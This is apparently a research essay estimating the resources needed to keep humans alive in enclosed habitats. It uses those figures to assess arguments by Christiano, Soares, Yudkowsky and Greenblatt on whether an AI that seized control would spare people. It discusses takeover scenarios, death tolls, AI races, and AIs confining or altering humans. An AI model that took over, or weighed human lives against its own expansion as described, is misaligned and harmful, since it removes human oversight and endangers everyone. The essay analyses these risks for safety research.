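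An agent that wanted all the sunlight it could get would lose less of it to enclosed habitats than to a reservation. Generating 80 terawatts with panels that are 20 per cent efficient takes 400 terawatts of sunlight, less than a four-hundredth of what Earth receives. Ten thousand people would need only 500 megawatts of sunlight. An agent that left most of Earth as it is would need fewer resources for the reservation, because the farms would already have air, water and light, and nobody would have to build or repair a habitat.

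### What better technology would change

Larger habitats might cost less per person, but the totals above assume no such saving because nobody has measured one. No crew in a closed system has been larger than the eight people in Biosphere 2. Turyshev scales the farm and most equipment in proportion to the number of residents, Meyer does the same for the pumps, and Salotti's savings from sharing are estimates. A large building needs less wall per person, and its residents can share spare parts, clinics and workshops. But food needs still grow in proportion to the population, and so does the electricity for lamps, which is more than half of Turyshev's total.

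Building one large habitat instead of several small ones would also put everyone at risk from the same accident. The 300 failure-free years of testing mentioned earlier would not be enough to rule out such an accident. By Turyshev's calculation, demonstrating a 99 per cent chance of surviving a century would take about 30,000 failure-free years.

A more capable agent could greatly reduce some requirements, most clearly labour, because robots could do the farming and repairs that took up about 36 hours of each Biosphere 2 crew member's week. Turyshev estimates that keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five full-time workers, which would strain a village, but software could cover the post easily. The residents would still have to raise their children and look after one another, unless machines took over that work too.

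Faster repairs would reduce the number of spare parts a settlement needs. Turyshev gives the example of 20 identical units that each last 30 years on average. A settlement would need eight spares to be 99 per cent sure of lasting five years without deliveries. If a local workshop could supply a replacement in about five weeks, one spare would be enough.

Keeping 30 tonnes of equipment per resident in working order would mean replacing about 1.5 tonnes a year, or 1.8 tonnes with 1 per cent population growth. Making all 1.8 tonnes on site raises Turyshev's total from 11.8 to 19.5 kilowatts. Varying the assumed equipment lifetimes moves the higher total between 17 and 26 kilowatts. For life support, chemical and medical equipment, Turyshev assumes 3 tonnes per resident and a ten-year life, or 300 kilograms of replacements a year. As a rough comparison, Harper and colleagues put spare parts and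 other supplies for the space station's machines at 343 to 467 kilograms per person a year, apparently not counting food.

By the same figures, making the original 30 tonnes would take about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours, as much electricity as the habitat uses in eleven years. An agent with its own factories could lower this by making equipment that lasts longer or using less of it. A habitat on Earth would also need less recycling than one in space. Esposito and colleagues conclude that settlements beyond Earth will have to combine recycling with local resources. On Earth, these include seawater, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, which machines could collect and purify even if people could not breathe the air.

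The quality of life the builder chooses can affect the mass per person more than the technology does. Among the starship designs that Hein and colleagues compare, one with towns of suburban density weighs about 100 tonnes per person without fuel, while another that imitates sparsely settled countryside weighs about 800,000.

Better lamps would save relatively little. A perfect lamp would cut the lighting for one person's wheat from 5.6 to about 4.4 kilowatts, and wheat that also reached its theoretical best would need 1.4. Making food without plants leaves more room for improvement. In theory, turning carbon dioxide and water into sugar takes only a few per cent more energy than the sugar contains, or about 125 watts per person. The processes described earlier would turn about a fifth of their electricity into food. A process that converted half would need about 240 watts to feed one person,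 bringing the whole habitat to perhaps 1 kilowatt per person. Eight billion people would then need 8 terawatts, a little over twice the world's present electricity. No such process exists, and its products would also have to supply protein, fats and vitamins.

Better equipment cannot reduce what the body uses, but a population of mixed ages needs somewhat less food per person than a crew of working adults. The resting-energy formula that Marin and colleagues use, adjusted for activity, gives an average of about 2,500 kilocalories a day for a moderately active 70-kilogram man and 60-kilogram woman, both aged 30. At 75, with less activity, the average is about 1,900. An agent could reduce food needs further only by choosing smaller people, keeping them inactive or changing their bodies.

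Better equipment cannot avoid waste heat either. If reactors supplied 80 terawatts for everyone, they would release 0.16 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, about a twentieth of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added. Removing heat from a habitat is harder in a hot climate than in a cool one. If the surroundings were at 100 °C, moving 10 kilowatts of heat out of a room at 25 °C would take at least 2.5 kilowatts of power, and about 5 with ordinary equipment. Human habitats would therefore need more power if they shared the planet with a planet-wide computer that ran hot.

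Off Earth, people also need shielding from cosmic rays. Turyshev estimates that keeping the dose to 10 millisieverts a year on Mars would take about 63,000 tonnes of soil per hectare, or 250 tonnes over each person's 40 square metres of living space. In one starship design that Hein and colleagues describe, shielding makes up more than 90 per cent of the habitat's mass. Robots could move the soil cheaply, but the layer would have to be just as thick. On Earth, every square metre already has about 10 tonnes of air above it.

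## Whether low cost would lead a powerful AI to keep people alive

Some writers argue that people would probably survive an AI takeover because keeping them alive would be so cheap. Their argument has three premises:

1. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of the agent's resources.
2. The agent, or someone it trades with, would care at least slightly whether people live.
3. When the price is tiny, slight concern is enough.

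If all three premises are true, at least some people would probably survive. The evidence on life support mainly concerns the first premise, while most of the dispute is about the other two.

### The case for survival

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them because it could put their matter and energy to other uses. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the post had skipped the main issue of whether an AI would be indifferent. He guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. For humanity, a trillionth is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend more than that on things they care little about, such as respecting gods they doubt exist.

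*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* (2024) reprints a longer exchange between the two. Christiano measures kindness by the share of its resources an agent would use to help weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity's share is well over a millionth, and asks why anyone should be confident that an AI's would be a million times smaller. Human preferences are numerous and untidy, and if an AI's are too, a few of them may well be kind. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and reward them for behaving kindly.

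Humans are so far the only example of a highly intelligent species, so this evidence is thin. Christiano also concedes that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to reason their way around it, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. He expects this continued training to remove kindness only if being kind puts the AI at a disadvantage during training.

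Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar case in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and gives more weight to trade. An AI that doesn't care about people could still have a reason to spare them. It might meet aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive, or it might engage in "acausal trade", in which agents who can never communicate each do what the other wants because they expect the other to do the same.

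### Cost as delay

A habitat's electricity use would be trivial for an agent that could spread across many galaxies. Greenblatt argues that the main drawback is delay, because the agent's industry would grow more slowly while the agent protected people. He estimates that the delay would probably be under a month and very likely under a year.

Delay matters because the universe is expanding, which carries distant galaxies out of reach. A probe leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are at present up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting brings that limit about one light-year closer. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost is

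3 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year,

or about 15 trillionths a month. This supports Greenblatt's estimate that the delay would cost well under a billionth of the agent's eventual resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion, so the agent would lose roughly one every sixteen months.

According to Greenblatt, preserving a habitable Earth would cost an agent the most, preserving people's living bodies would cost less, and preserving uploads (digital copies of their minds) would cost the least. The next table combines Greenblatt's figures with the rate of loss above.

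| What the agent preserves | Share of eventual resources | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| A habitable Earth | Under a billionth | Up to 5.5 years |
| Living people, in shelters | Up to about 15 trillionths | Up to a month |
| Uploads only | About a trillionth | 2 days |

How much an agent cares about people therefore makes a large difference, even at this scale. An agent willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people could preserve Earth, while one willing to spend only a trillionth could accept a delay of two days, which might not be long enough to build shelters.

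### A reason to pay

Critics of the argument mostly accept that keeping people alive would take few of a powerful AI's resources. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that keeping forty-one stones in your house would take almost no effort, but you probably don't do it because you have no reason to. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) compares sparing Earth's sunlight to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, giving someone $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but would pay only if he wanted to.

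This refutes the claim that people would be safe simply because the universe is large, but not Christiano's argument, which assumes that the AI has some concern for people. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, arguing that making an AI care a tiny bit is as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only occasionally still needs all of Windows 11. The comparison is sound if concern for people has to be designed in full. Christiano replies that nobody designed humans to be kind either, so some kindness might arise without anyone knowing how to produce it.

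Soares also doubts that a small preference about people would lead an AI to keep them as they are. He says he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer something close to human survival and spend its resources on that instead. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, claims more broadly that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem.

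The third premise also depends on how the agent weighs its concerns. A reader commenting on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 unit and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. This AI would give up to 8 million stars to save eight billion people. Since that is a negligible share of the universe, the commenter concludes that the AI would slow its expansion to spare them.

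But if each galaxy has 100 billion stars, an AI that waits loses about 8 million stars an hour. The AI in the example would accept a delay of only about one hour. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person's life at about three quarters of a star.

An agent that sets aside a share of its resources for each of its concerns, however rich it becomes, would keep people alive if this took only a small percentage of those resources. An agent that compares absolute amounts might not, because a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is still four galaxies. Defenders of the argument have the first type of agent in mind, and point out that most people would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain one more galaxy.

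### Impatience, races and neglect

Greenblatt lists three situations in which slight concern would not be enough.

An impatient AI would lose more by delaying its expansion to keep people alive. The low estimate of that loss assumes that the AI values a galaxy reached in a billion years as much as one reached soon. Greenblatt thinks slight concern for people might not be enough to save them if the AI lost much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. A person with ordinary impatience, who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, loses about 0.25 per cent by waiting a month, or 2,500 times that level. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, since the AI would gain less from one and might prefer to make a deal with people.

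Another is a race between AIs. Suppose two rivals are equally large and each doubles in size every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half as large as the other, and its share of their combined resources falls from a half to a third. An AI that would give up a billionth of its resources might refuse to give up a third of its share. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The rivals could avoid this by agreeing that both will wait, but only if each can trust the other.

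The last is neglect. People and organisations rarely pursue very small aims well when those aims need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, and an AI might have the same failing. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better able to attend to such aims.

### Greenblatt's probabilities

Greenblatt calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. He gives an 85 per cent chance that an AI which had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive would not suffice:

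0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7.

He then lowers the risk somewhat, because some AIs might care a good deal more and others might not want rapid industrial growth. Industry is only one of the three causes of death he considers:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | About 30% of people on average | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
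| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion has not caused extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

All these figures are conditional on a takeover. Cheap life support could reduce deaths from industrial expansion, but it would do little to prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI deciding whether to kill people to win a conflict would weigh their lives against its chance of winning, and the cost of feeding them would hardly affect the decision.

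The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent estimate. The commenter who gave the example about stars puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Greenblatt agrees that an AI with full power and no motive to spare people would kill them all, so if the commenter's figure is right, Greenblatt's reasoning implies that extinction is very likely. Neither estimate would change if each person needed twice as much electricity.

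John Clark Levin (2026) disagrees with Greenblatt for a different reason. Levin expects people to fight back if industry threatens to make Earth uninhabitable, after which the AI would either lose early or set out to exterminate them. That leaves few outcomes in which about half of humanity dies. Levin's estimates imply that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. Levin groups extinction with an outcome in which the AI keeps a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions.

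### Early and late costs

The share of its resources that an AI would need to spend on people depends on when it supports them. In an online exchange about whether people could keep a place in an economy run by AIs, one participant argued that the energy and land a person needs could support AI doing far more valuable work, so firms that employed people would lose to firms that did not. The other replied that feeding everyone costs around 1 per cent of world output, and that this share would shrink as AI made the economy grow. The first answered that food alone was a low standard, and that living as comfortably as people do today would take closer to 100 per cent of present output.

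One per cent of world output is a plausible figure for bare survival. With output at about $115 trillion, that is roughly 38 cents per person per day, enough to buy a day's calories as bulk grain. But that price depends on a habitable Earth. Without one, people would need enclosed habitats, which would use 10 kilowatts or so per person. The next table shows what share of the available electricity or energy this would take as an AI's economy grew.

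| Supply | Everyone | 1 million people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's electricity, 3.5 TW | 23 times the supply | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| A thousand times as much | 2.3% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The middle row could be the most dangerous stage. If reactors on Earth produced 3,500 terawatts, they would release about 7 watts of heat per square metre, roughly twice the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added. Many people might then need shelter at a time when housing everyone would still take a noticeable share of the available resources.

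Building the habitats would be a larger burden than running them. By Turyshev's figures, making each resident's 30 tonnes of equipment takes about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours. For eight billion people, that would use the entire 3,500 terawatts for about 105 days. An AI with its own factories could leave out the factories, vehicles and tools, which make up half of the equipment, and cut the time to about 50 days. That is longer than the month Greenblatt thinks likely, but one more doubling of the economy would cut it to about 26 days.

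The AI could therefore shorten the delay by waiting to shelter people until its economy was larger, as long as Earth stayed habitable in the meantime. It could expand at full speed, pause to move people into shelters before conditions became lethal, and then continue. The length of the pause would depend on how fast its industry grew and how soon that industry damaged the climate, neither of which life-support experiments have measured.

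One limit on speed is the time crops take to grow. In the German chambers, wheat took about 75 days to ripen, so each new resident would need roughly 47 kilograms of dry food to last until the first harvest. For eight billion people, that is about 370 million tonnes, less than half of the cereals the world normally holds in stock. With enough food stored, the AI could resume its expansion without waiting for crops.

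*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues that the main danger comes during the transition, before AIs have an overwhelming advantage. In that period, keeping people alive could be risky as well as resource-intensive, since the AI would have to guard against people building a rival. The paper argues that once AIs had that advantage, people would probably survive with a tiny share of resources, provided the AIs cared about them at least slightly.

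Keeping a small group alive would take few resources even at the start. The equipment for 10,000 people would take as much electricity as the world now generates in about three hours. An AI in a close race might refuse to pause for a month to save everyone, but it could still build a few habitats without falling noticeably behind.

### Keeping some people and keeping people well

The argument's conclusion is that some people would probably survive. It does not follow that most would, or that the survivors would live well. An agent with only a slight motive would tend to choose the cheapest arrangement that satisfied it, and that depends on exactly what it wanted:

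| What the agent wants | Cheapest arrangement that might satisfy it | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| The human species continues | About 500 people with a reliable bank of frozen embryos | 5 MW |
| A population lasts without such a bank | About 10,000 people in several habitats | 100 MW |
| Everyone now alive survives | Habitats for eight billion people | 80 TW |
| People go on living as they choose | A habitable Earth | Little, but industry must slow down or move into space |

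Keeping everyone alive in habitats takes 16 million times as much electricity as keeping 500 people alive to preserve the species. Either might count as keeping humans alive, but an agent that cared only about the species would have no reason to save more than those 500.

Christiano's idea of kindness is more demanding, because it means caring about what existing people want. An AI with that motive would try to save everyone, and would probably preserve Earth if it could. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the book's website, questions whether such a motive would remain intact alongside the AI's other preferences. It compares the AI to conservationists who might remove mosquitoes that kill children from nature if they could, and suggests that an AI might similarly alter the people it preserved. Christiano answers that someone trying to help would usually ask the people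 affected and stop if they objected. During the exchange, Soares moved somewhat towards the view that an AI might keep existing people and change them, though he still thought this unlikely.

An AI might also value people for reasons unrelated to their welfare. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* points out that an AI interested in its own history could keep records of people without keeping them alive. A buyer who wanted living humans might be satisfied with a few. Greenblatt counts people who are drastically altered without their consent as dead, but not people who are confined, so the survivors in his estimate could include people living permanently in shelters.

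*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about how survivors would live. It argues that farmers keep animals in bad conditions because this makes meat cheaper, but an advanced AI would have no work for people and so would gain nothing by mistreating them. The life-support figures partly support this argument, since good light, fresh air and company take little electricity.

Other measures would save more, such as keeping people inactive and, above all, keeping fewer of them. People could move away only if there were spare habitats or Earth stayed habitable, and keeping Earth habitable is the most expensive option in Greenblatt's ranking. An AI that only wanted people to survive could therefore end up keeping a small, confined population, even if it didn't want to harm anyone.
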